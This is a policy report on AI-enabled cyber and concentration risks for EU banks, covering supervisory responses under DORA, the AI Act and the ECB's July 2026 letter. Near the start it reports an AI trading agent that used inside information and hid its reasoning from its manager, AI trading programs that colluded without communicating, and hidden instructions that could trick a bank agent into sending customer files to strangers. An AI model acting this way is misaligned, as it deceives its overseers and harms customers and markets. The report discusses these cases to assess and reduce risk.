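The damage from hidden instructions depends mostly on **what the AI system can access and do**. If a model can only summarise loan applications, a successful trick produces a misleading summary. An agent that can also open customer files and send emails could be tricked into sending those files to a stranger. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore helps even when the bank can't prevent the trick. For example, a refund agent limited to €50 per refund and 20 refunds a day can pay out at most €1,000 a day.

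An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Lagarde cited an experiment in which an AI model, playing a trader in a simulation, acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. The researchers had set up the situation, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a bank's agent would do this. But it suggests that a bank shouldn't rely on an agent's explanation of a trade. A separate record of what the agent read and did would be more useful.

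On 1 August 2012, a faulty trading program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the company lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The program did not use AI, but the loss is the closest real example of the damage an AI agent could do with the same authority and no automatic cut-off.

The ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee has warned that **similar models at many firms** could also destabilise markets. If twenty banks hold the same bond and their models recommend selling it after price falls ranging from 1% to 10%, a 2% fall would prompt only a few sales. If all twenty use the same model, and it recommends selling after a 2% fall, they would all sell at once and push the price down further. Buying models from different companies would help only if the models reacted differently, and they might not if their makers trained them on much the same data.

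Lagarde also cited research in which AI trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. This is a problem for regulators, who usually look for messages between traders as evidence of collusion.

Neither the EBA's June report nor the press accounts of Lagarde's speech give an example of a bank that lost money through any of these weaknesses. Banks have little reason to publicise small losses, so some may have occurred. The public evidence looks like this:

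| Weakness | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | The Copilot flaw | Real flaw, no known loss |
| Hidden instructions | The Copilot flaw | Real flaw, no known loss |
| Agents with too much authority | A simulated trader; Knight Capital's loss from ordinary software | Feared for AI, documented for other automation |
| Similar models reacting alike | Warning from the ESRB's scientific committee | Feared |
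| Trading programs that collude | A simulated market | Feared |

Most current systems have little autonomy, which is probably one reason there are no known losses. The record so far is not evidence about agents that banks have yet to deploy.

### How a shared provider spreads a disruption

A weakness in an AI assistant that a bank built itself mainly affects that bank, but banks that rent an assistant from the same company may all have the same weakness. Banks that share a provider of cloud computing, payment software or other non-AI services face the same problem.

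Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance per year that their technology provider fails. They might each have their own provider, with independent failures, or all share one.

| Each year | Ten separate providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks hit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is hit | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are hit together | practically zero | 1% |

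The average bank is equally safe in both cases. With a shared provider, years with an outage are rarer, but every outage hits all ten banks.

Whether sharing a provider is worse than using separate ones depends on how the harm grows as more banks are hit at once. When one bank's payments fail, customers can use a card from another bank, and shops still receive most of their money. When payments fail at ten banks together, customers have fewer alternatives, and companies waiting for payments from one another may all run short of cash.

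If ten simultaneous failures do ten times as much harm as one, sharing a provider does not change the expected harm. If the harm instead grows with the square of the number of banks that fail at once, one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten together do 100. The expected harm per year is then about 0.11 units with separate providers and 1 unit with a shared one. The shared provider would have to fail about one-ninth as often as the separate ones to bring the expected harm down to the same level.

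The illustration assumes that everyone knows which banks share a provider. In practice, ten banks could each buy software from a different company, and all ten companies could rent servers from the same cloud company. Each bank would seem from its contracts to have its own supplier, but a failure at the cloud company could stop all ten banks' software.

### Outages at shared systems

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, disrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in the UK. The fault began in data centres in Virginia, where automated programs left the address record of a database service empty. Other programs could no longer find the database, which many other AWS services depended on. AWS restored the record in under three hours, but the resulting failures lasted much of the day.

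Neither an attacker nor an AI model caused the outage. The three British banks belong to the same group, so a customer who kept a Halifax account as a backup for a Lloyds account could have had trouble with both. The outage also shows that a bank can't judge its exposure just from the location of its own servers. Some of AWS's worldwide functions relied on Virginia, so a data centre in Europe gave only partial protection.

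Failures of public infrastructure can also disrupt many banks at once. In February 2025 an outage of TARGET2, the central banks' system for large euro payments, stopped payments, securities settlement and transfers of liquidity for several hours, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Two months later, a power blackout in Spain and Portugal disrupted all parts of the financial sector there. A bank in Madrid could have lost power at the same time as its competitors even if it used a different cloud company.

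### Major incidents in 2025

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) found that financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major ICT-related incidents for 2025. More than 60% were at banks, which had an average of 0.57 incidents each. The ESAs attribute jumps in the monthly totals to a TARGET2 outage in February, a blackout in April and two events in May that each affected several firms.

About 10% of the incidents involved cybersecurity, compared with 51% for system failures, 27% for external events and 18% for payment-related problems, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* (2026). That is about 340 cybersecurity incidents and 1,700 system failures. The shares add up to 106%, probably because a firm can assign one incident to several types.

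Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, and nearly 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients. Only 1% affected more than a million transactions. However, about a third affected more than one country, and nearly 8% affected more than ten.

The EBA's June figure of over 18,000 is higher than the total of 3,383 mainly because it counts reports rather than incidents. A firm that completes the process files at least three reports on each incident. The first is due within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of the incident, and the last within a month of the intermediate report.

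The two figures also cover different periods and cases. The 18,000 reports run to March 2026, while the 3,383 incidents all occurred in 2025. The ESAs also left out about 15% of notified incidents because they had not received a final report by 5 February 2026. Adding these back gives roughly 4,000 incidents for 2025. If incidents continued at the same rate until the end of March, the EBA's period would include about 5,000 incidents, or 3.6 reports per incident. That ratio is plausible, so the two figures are compatible.

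Even 3,383 overstates the number of separate failures, because when a shared provider fails, each affected firm reports its own incident. If the provider serves twenty banks and all of them suffer major disruption, that one failure adds twenty incidents and at least sixty reports to the statistics. The ESAs note that many small banks within a group rely on the same large suppliers for their core systems, so one failure can generate dozens of incidents.

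This also affects the finding that almost a third of the incidents originated with third parties. Suppose banks have 100 separate failures of their own in a year, and two providers fail, each affecting 25 banks. Third parties would then account for 50 of 150 incidents, or a third, but only 2 of 102 failures. The statistic reasonably measures how often third parties cause incidents at banks, but it does not show that outside providers are less reliable than banks. The third parties also include other financial firms and infrastructure operators, so technology companies alone must account for a smaller share.

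The ESAs wrote that the low number of cybersecurity incidents "seems to suggest" that banks' safeguards were generally effective. The low number may also reflect how firms classify incidents. If attackers shut down a supplier, a bank might report the lost service as an external event. The data also end in December 2025, before the most capable AI models for finding software flaws appeared. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) still urges firms to strengthen their security because of such models.

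The incident data support the concern about providers in the EBA's November warning more than the concern about attackers. In 2025, ordinary faults disrupted financial firms far more often than cyberattacks did, and several of the largest peaks in incidents came from failures that many firms shared. But incident counts are a poor guide to the worst case, because a theft like the one at Arkéa would add only one incident to the total.

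### Dependence on American AI

A provider can also stop serving European banks because its government tells it to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare, and Europe abruptly lost access. Days later in Venice, Lagarde called the episode a reminder of Europe's "profound vulnerability" and its dependence on a handful of companies in one country, Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU* reported.

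The US had already restricted exports of AI technology under President Biden, whose AI Diffusion Rule set different conditions for selling advanced chips to western Europe and to much of eastern Europe. The June directive extended export controls from hardware to the models themselves, suddenly and without clear reasons, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. Limits on chips slow the construction of new data centres, which gives banks time to adjust, but a limit on a model can immediately cut off a service that a bank already uses.

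Lagarde gave a less reassuring account of the models' return than Lawfare did. She said the model for general use came back after some weeks, while the other remained available only to organisations that the US administration had vetted.

The episode is strong evidence that a model can be withdrawn suddenly, but it is little help in estimating how much damage a withdrawal would do. Anthropic had launched the general-use model, apparently Claude Fable 5, only on 9 June, so banks had three days to build anything on it. The directive also covered just two models, so a bank whose chatbot ran on an older model could carry on as before.

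The damage would be greater if banks had used a model for years, especially if they had cut the staff who used to do the work. It would also depend more on how quickly they could switch to another model than on the supplier's nationality. Suppose a bank has an AI agent check 10,000 payments a day and keeps enough employees to check 1,000. If it loses the model for ten working days, 90,000 payments go unchecked or wait in a queue. If it can switch to another model within a day, the backlog is at most 9,000.

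In Vienna, Lagarde said that if access to AI were withdrawn or its terms changed, the effects would "reach every sector at once", and that a trade partner could use this in negotiations over tariffs or digital taxes. According to Stan, she said that the US hosts three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%. American developers produced 59 notable models last year, Chinese developers 35, and French and British developers one each.

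These numbers show how few European alternatives exist, but they do not prove that the US would threaten to cut off access. American companies would lose customers and trust if it did. Still, banks have reason to prepare for a cut-off even if they think one is unlikely.

Lagarde wants Europe to build its own AI, which would be expensive and would not give banks a replacement model next year. She put the shortfall in European data centres at up to €600 billion over the next ten years. *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns* (Roux, 2026) reports that the ESRB has also called on the EU to increase its capacity and "strategic autonomy" in frontier AI. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, Lagarde also used her Frankfurt speech to call for global cooperation on frontier models, pointing out that the US and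 the Soviet Union had agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals while they were rivals.

A bank can reduce the risk sooner by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. Nobody can withdraw the bank's copy, though it will gradually fall behind newer models. The bank also needs computers and specialists to run it. If the bank rents the computers from an American cloud company, it still depends on a US supplier.

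### Large providers or several smaller ones

The main arguments for using large providers are security and scale. A big cloud company can employ hundreds of security specialists, watch for attacks at all hours and move work to another data centre when one fails, which a savings bank with ten IT employees cannot do. Leaving a large provider could therefore increase the risk of a successful attack on the banks that the EBA feared might respond too slowly to frontier models.

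Those who want banks to use more suppliers point to failures that no single bank can prevent. A bank that relies on one company also has little bargaining power over prices, security checks or contract terms. GRC Report's *Europe's Banks Face a New Risk Map* (2026) notes that many of the sector's largest technology dependencies lie outside direct banking supervision. However, the DORA rules on critical providers now cover some of them.

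But more suppliers do not always make a bank safer. Suppose a bank's payment service runs on one provider with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the bank moves the login system to a second provider with the same reliability, customers can pay only when both are working, and the chance of an outage rises to almost 2%. If instead each provider can run the whole service alone, and their failures are independent, the chance falls to 0.01%.

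Only the second arrangement protects the bank, but it costs much more because the bank has to keep its data up to date in both places, train staff on two systems and practise the switch. During a real outage, the bank may well find that the backup lacks a program that staff forgot to copy.

Every extra provider also gives attackers another possible way in. Arkéa said its attackers came through a provider's platform. If each provider with access to a bank's network has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker through, a bank with five providers faces a yearly risk of almost 5%. Adding providers may help a bank prevent an outage, but it may also make theft easier if the bank doesn't restrict what each one can reach.

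A bank's choice of a second supplier also depends on which danger it wants to avoid. Using two American cloud companies helps if one has a technical fault, but not if the US government restricts both. A European backup would help in both cases, as long as it doesn't run on American servers or software that the same restriction would stop.

Whether a backup is worth paying for depends on the service. A complete duplicate of a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours would be wasteful, because an outage is only a nuisance. But households and companies can run into trouble within hours if they can't make payments or access their accounts. A tested backup for these services is worth considerable expense, even if it is slower and offers only basic transfers.

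A bank acting in its own interest may still buy too little protection. Each bank in the earlier illustration has a 1% chance of an outage whether or not it shares a provider, so it has no reason of its own to pay for a separate one. It may even prefer to go down at the same time as its competitors, since customers are less likely to leave for a bank that also had an outage. The extra harm from ten simultaneous outages falls largely on customers and the wider economy, which is the main argument for having supervisors look at the whole sector's suppliers instead of leaving the choice to each bank.

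## What supervisors and EU law require of banks

Supervisors need to know who supplies whom to monitor risks among the whole sector's suppliers, so DORA requires every bank to keep a register of its contracts with technology providers. Supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the ESAs. DORA also regulates how each bank manages its own systems. It applies to about twenty types of financial firm, including insurers and crypto companies.

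### Managing ICT risk

DORA makes a bank's board responsible for ICT risk. The board must approve the bank's strategy and budget for managing that risk, and its members must learn enough about technology to judge what their staff tell them.

A bank must list its systems and record which services depend on them. If the maker of a database program announces a serious flaw, staff can then look up which payment servers run that program. Without a good list, staff would have to search for the servers while attackers may already be looking for them. The bank must also protect and monitor its systems, plan how to recover them, and keep backups separate from the originals so that ransomware cannot lock both.

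The detailed rules require weekly scans for vulnerabilities in the systems behind critical services, but they set no deadline for installing patches. Each bank sets its own deadlines, and its supervisor judges whether they are short enough. The ECB could therefore decide, without any change in the law, that monthly patching was no longer adequate.

### Reporting incidents

A bank must report an incident that affects a critical service if either an attacker has got into its systems in a way that may lead to a loss of data, or the incident crosses at least two of several thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime for a critical service, costs above €100,000, and effects in two or more EU countries. A three-hour payment outage that costs the bank €150,000 is therefore reportable even if no attacker was involved.

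The bank must submit the first report within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank has good reason to classify the incident after those 24 hours, it must report within 4 hours of doing so. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the intermediate report.

Suppose a bank notices a problem at 9:00 on Monday and files every report at the last moment:

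| Report | If the bank classifies the incident at noon on Monday | If it classifies it at 8:00 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 16:00 on Monday | 9:00 on Tuesday |
| Intermediate | 16:00 on Thursday | 9:00 on Friday |
| Final | One month after the intermediate report | One month after the intermediate report |

Supervisors enforce reporting deadlines. Before DORA applied, the ECB fined the Spanish bank Abanca about €3.1 million for knowingly missing a two-hour deadline to report a cyber incident in 2019.

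Early reports are most useful when the same attack could hit other banks. But a breach at a supplier may not count as a major incident until it affects one of the bank's critical services. Crédit Mutuel Arkéa saw signs of a breach at its provider five days before the thieves moved any money, and it told the authorities. DORA makes reporting a serious threat of this kind voluntary, so a bank can often choose to wait.

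### Testing defences

Banks must test the systems behind their critical services at least once a year. Supervisors also select certain firms, including the largest banks, for a much harder exercise called threat-led penetration testing. The testers study how criminals attack banks, then try to break into the bank's live systems, usually for at least twelve weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice an intruder.

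These exercises take place at least once every three years, although supervisors can change the interval. A bank that finished one in January 2026 tested itself against attackers who did not have a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If the bank waits the full three years, its next exercise will be in 2029. The yearly tests partly cover the time in between, but they do not have to imitate a determined attacker.

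### Contracts with suppliers

A bank that rents its computers is still responsible for them under DORA. Its contracts for critical services must give it the right to inspect the supplier, require the supplier to help during an incident, and allow enough time to move elsewhere if the contract ends. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* connects these rules to the ECB's July call for banks to find out how well prepared their suppliers are.

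Contracts can limit how fast a bank closes a vulnerability. If a supplier has promised to install critical patches within 30 days, the bank cannot meet a 3-day target for that system, however quickly its own staff work. It has to negotiate a shorter period, but a small savings bank has little bargaining power with one of the world's largest cloud companies.

### EU oversight of critical providers

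Direct oversight is meant to make up for that weakness. The ESAs use the registers to find providers whose failure would harm many firms and which those firms could not easily replace. In November 2025 they designated the first 19 critical providers:

| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
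| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and banking software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list, although banks can rent AI models through some of the cloud companies that are. The security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024, is not on it either. The list covers much of the technology that banks share, but a company outside it can still cause a widespread failure.

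One of the three ESAs acts as Lead Overseer for each provider. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect premises and recommend changes, for instance to how the provider handles patches or uses subcontractors. If the provider refuses to hand over information or let inspectors in, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

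The overseer cannot use these penalties to make a provider follow a recommendation. The provider has 60 days to agree to comply or explain why it won't, and the overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, banking supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. A provider might doubt that they would give such an order, because a bank that suddenly leaves its cloud provider could suffer the kind of outage that supervisors want to prevent.

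DORA also gives the ESAs no way to keep a service running in Europe if the US government orders the provider to withdraw it. They could only check beforehand whether banks had a workable alternative.

Oversight of AI risks is at an early stage. The ESAs' joint statement of 31 July 2026, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, describes talks with relevant critical providers about how they deal with frontier models. The ESAs used the answers to plan their work for 2027, when they expect examinations to cover AI-related threats. They have only begun to adapt their examination methods, so a bank should not yet assume that an overseer has checked its cloud provider's defences against AI-assisted attacks.

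### How the AI Act affects banks

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used, and has separate rules for the companies that make general-purpose models. For banks, the most important use is assessing an individual's creditworthiness, which the Act classes as high-risk. A bank using AI for this will need human oversight, records of what the system did, and an assessment of how it could affect people's rights.

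The Act's high-risk rules exempt AI that detects financial fraud. They also don't cover AI that assesses companies, so they would not apply to a model that reads hidden instructions in a firm's loan application. DORA would still apply to the bank's system in both cases.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
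| 2 August 2026 | Commission power to fine those makers; duty to make clear to customers that a chatbot is a machine |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to the date in the table.

The rules for model makers have more to do with cyberattacks. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must assess the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) predicts that criminals will eventually obtain models as capable as those now reserved for defenders, through leaks, theft, their own development or open access. Better security at an AI company can delay leaks and theft, but it can't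 stop criminals from downloading a model that its maker has published.

### The ECB's letter of July 2026

On 7 July, Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executive of every significant bank. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, required each bank to assess how AI changed the threats it faced and to send its supervisors an action plan by 31 October. It also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026).

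In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster, improve their monitoring and check that their controls on suppliers were good enough. They should start with the systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. The longer-term work includes replacing old technology, dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and practising recovery from an attack. Buch told banks to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences.

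The plans had to name concrete measures, the people responsible, the resources and the timetable. Supervisors can't check a vague promise to "improve patching", but if a bank writes that from January it will patch internet-facing systems within three days and hire five engineers to do it, they can check in February whether it has done so.

The October deadline applied to the plan, so a bank could meet it and still have years of repairs ahead. Buch offered the detailed actions in the letter's annex for banks to consider and did not make each one compulsory. But she wanted banks to fix "without delay" the weaknesses that supervisors had already found. If a bank fails to do so, the ECB can turn its request into a binding decision and charge the bank a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the bank does not comply.

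Crédit Mutuel Arkéa belongs to a group that the ECB supervises directly, so the plan covering it was due the day before the thieves made their first transfers. The letter had asked banks to watch their connections to third parties. Neither the bank nor the ECB has published the plan, so it is unclear whether the plan dealt with the connection the thieves used. Even a good plan written in October might have come too late to change that connection.

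Buch gave banks some relief in return for the extra work. The ECB moved the deadline for its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider postponing inspections and other tasks case by case. The later deadline gives bank staff more time for repairs but delays supervisors' regular data by five months.

### The ESRB and the Bank of England

The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on the same day as the ECB's letter. It addressed the warning to the financial system in general and set no deadline for any bank. It wants supervisors to take the danger into account in their work, and its board will reassess the situation every quarter.

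The ESRB was more worried than the ECB about the gaps between Europe and the countries that make the best AI models, between attackers and defenders, and between well-funded and poorer institutions. A poorly defended bank can endanger others through the systems they share, so even large, well-defended banks have a reason to care about the security of smaller ones.

The ESRB also opposed giving only some types of institution or some countries access to frontier models. If German banks could search their software with the best model and Greek banks could not, customers and investors might treat Greek banks as riskier. But releasing a dangerous model to every bank in Europe increases the number of users who could leak or misuse it. The ESRB called for "adequate and proportionate" access, which leaves open how many institutions should have it.

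The Bank of England made a similar argument in its July *Financial Stability Report*, which places no duty on banks in the EU. The Bank expected frontier AI to help defenders while making attacks more sophisticated and damaging, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). British banks are outside DORA and follow UK rules, which require a bank to decide how long each important service could be down before the outage caused intolerable harm, and to be able to restore the service within that time.

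### The ESAs' joint statement and September update

The ESAs' statement of 31 July went to the whole financial sector, including the smaller banks that the ECB's letter did not reach. It created no new requirements and set no deadline. The ESAs encouraged firms to adjust how they prevent, detect and recover from attacks, in proportion to their size and risk.

Their examples would still change practice at many banks. They suggested scanning for vulnerabilities continuously, and warned that yearly penetration tests may not be enough. They also suggested patching high-risk systems automatically and gradually extending this to backups. If a bank patches only its main payment server and switches to an unpatched backup during an attack, the attackers could break in again.

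Automatic patching could also spread a faulty update to both the main and backup systems before anyone notices. The ESAs therefore recommended automated testing, clear rules on which patches to include, and a way to return to the old version. A bank could install an urgent patch on the main server at once and on the backup a few hours later. The backup would remain exposed for those hours, but the bank could switch to it if the patch failed.

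In September the ESAs followed with a risk update, the EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026). It also named private credit (lending by funds and other investors outside the banking system) as a key vulnerability. The update is a risk assessment, so it did not require banks to file anything.

Smaller banks therefore have the same duties under DORA as before, but no common EU deadline for an AI action plan, though national supervisors can set their own. In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a law firm says it is reasonable to expect Germany's BaFin and other national authorities to follow the ECB. If they do so at different speeds, similar savings banks in neighbouring countries could temporarily face different demands.

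### How ready the banks are

The ECB's 2026 supervisory review is the best recent evidence of how well large banks meet these expectations. It covered 108 banks, according to Banca d'Italia's *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico* (2026). Walker reported ICT and cyber deficiencies at 92% of lenders, which would be about 99 of those banks, and about 80 would have received poor scores.

Supervisors score each area of risk from 1, the lowest risk, to 4, the highest. A poor score presumably means a 3 or a 4. The score combines a bank's exposure to risk with how well it controls that risk, so a bank with thousands of old systems in fifteen countries can score badly even if its security team is competent. Deficiencies were found at 92% of the banks, but nearly three-quarters received a poor score, which implies that almost a fifth had deficiencies and still received an acceptable score.

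The scores help determine how much extra capital the ECB requires of each bank. But the ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027, so the ICT findings did not lead to a general increase. This is sensible, because an increase of 0.1 percentage points would require a bank with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets to hold €50 million more capital without making its payment servers any safer. Supervisors can instead order the bank to fix a particular fault by a particular date.

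These weaknesses predate the current frontier models. Operational and ICT risk was already the weakest part of the 2025 review, according to Management Solutions' *Supervisory Priorities for 2026*. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond if an attack had damaged their main databases, and made 28 of them carry out a recovery test. It found "room for improvement", including in how banks would keep their business running, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024).

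Two years later, Buch was still asking banks to deal with unresolved findings from that test. Some repairs, such as replacing the program that holds all customer accounts, take years. But it is hard to blame the sudden arrival of AI for a fault that supervisors pointed out in 2024 and that a bank still hasn't fixed.

The EBA's February 2026 follow-up review found some progress among national authorities. It examined supervisors' methods, so it does not show whether banks became safer. It is still relevant to smaller banks, whose faults the ECB's review would not reveal. If a national authority has too few specialists, those banks may look healthier only because nobody has inspected them closely.

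### Whether the rules are enough

The ESAs called DORA and the AI Act "a solid foundation" for dealing with frontier models. But five weeks earlier, the ESRB had warned that simultaneous attacks on many institutions could permanently raise systemic cyber risk, for which "no fully effective mitigation framework" existed. Both can be right, since DORA regulates how individual banks prepare, and good preparation at each bank may not stop an attack on software they all use.

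The EU has a framework in which financial authorities share information and coordinate during a large cross-border cyber incident. It could help them warn banks quickly, but the banks would still depend on the maker of the vulnerable software for a patch.

The criticism sharpened in December. In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reported a call for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

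The argument for quick answers is that AI develops faster than regulators act, so the threat can change noticeably between a supervisor's request and a bank's answer. The ECB gave banks almost four months to write their plans, about as long as Chinese models took to match Mythos on simpler tests, and it still has to compare the plans and share its conclusions. The ESAs will examine critical providers' readiness for AI threats in 2027.

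Quick measures could include a shared list of contacts at every large bank and provider, or an agreement on which connections to cut first when a supplier is breached. Both are cheap and would remain useful if the threat proved smaller than expected. Rushing patches onto payment systems is riskier. An imperfect fix is easier to justify when the bank can reverse it within minutes.

The complaint about technology companies points to a gap in DORA, which holds banks responsible for software vulnerabilities that only the maker can fix. Buch likewise told banks that they remain "fully accountable" for the risks of outsourced ICT services. This accountability gives banks a reason to choose careful suppliers, but it doesn't help much when there are only two or three to choose from.

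Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of software and hardware to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. But the law applies in full only from December 2027, and it largely leaves out services that run entirely in the cloud. Several of the largest software makers are on the list of critical providers, so those who want faster action could ask the ESAs to make patching a priority in the 2027 examinations.

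Banks and their associations, including the European Banking Federation, have objected to the cost and overlap of EU rules. If thieves copy a customer database, for example, the bank has to send its first DORA report to the financial supervisor within hours, and it generally has 72 hours to notify a different authority under data protection law. If the thieves used a flaw in the bank's own mobile app, it may have to file a third report under the Cyber Resilience Act. The staff who write these reports may also be the ones trying to remove the intruders from the bank's systems.

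The ESRB accepts part of this argument and lists regulatory obligations among the things that slow defenders down. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for the incident reports that firms must submit under several EU laws. This would spare banks some duplicate forms, but they would still have to collect the facts for each law. The ECB made a smaller concession, with immediate effect, when it postponed its questionnaire.

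The ESAs address concerns about cost through proportionality, which lets a small bank with simple systems do less than a large one. This works for controls whose cost grows with the number of systems, such as scanning, but less well for fixed costs, such as having someone available to respond overnight. Several small banks could share an overnight team, as many already share software, but they would then depend on one more common supplier.
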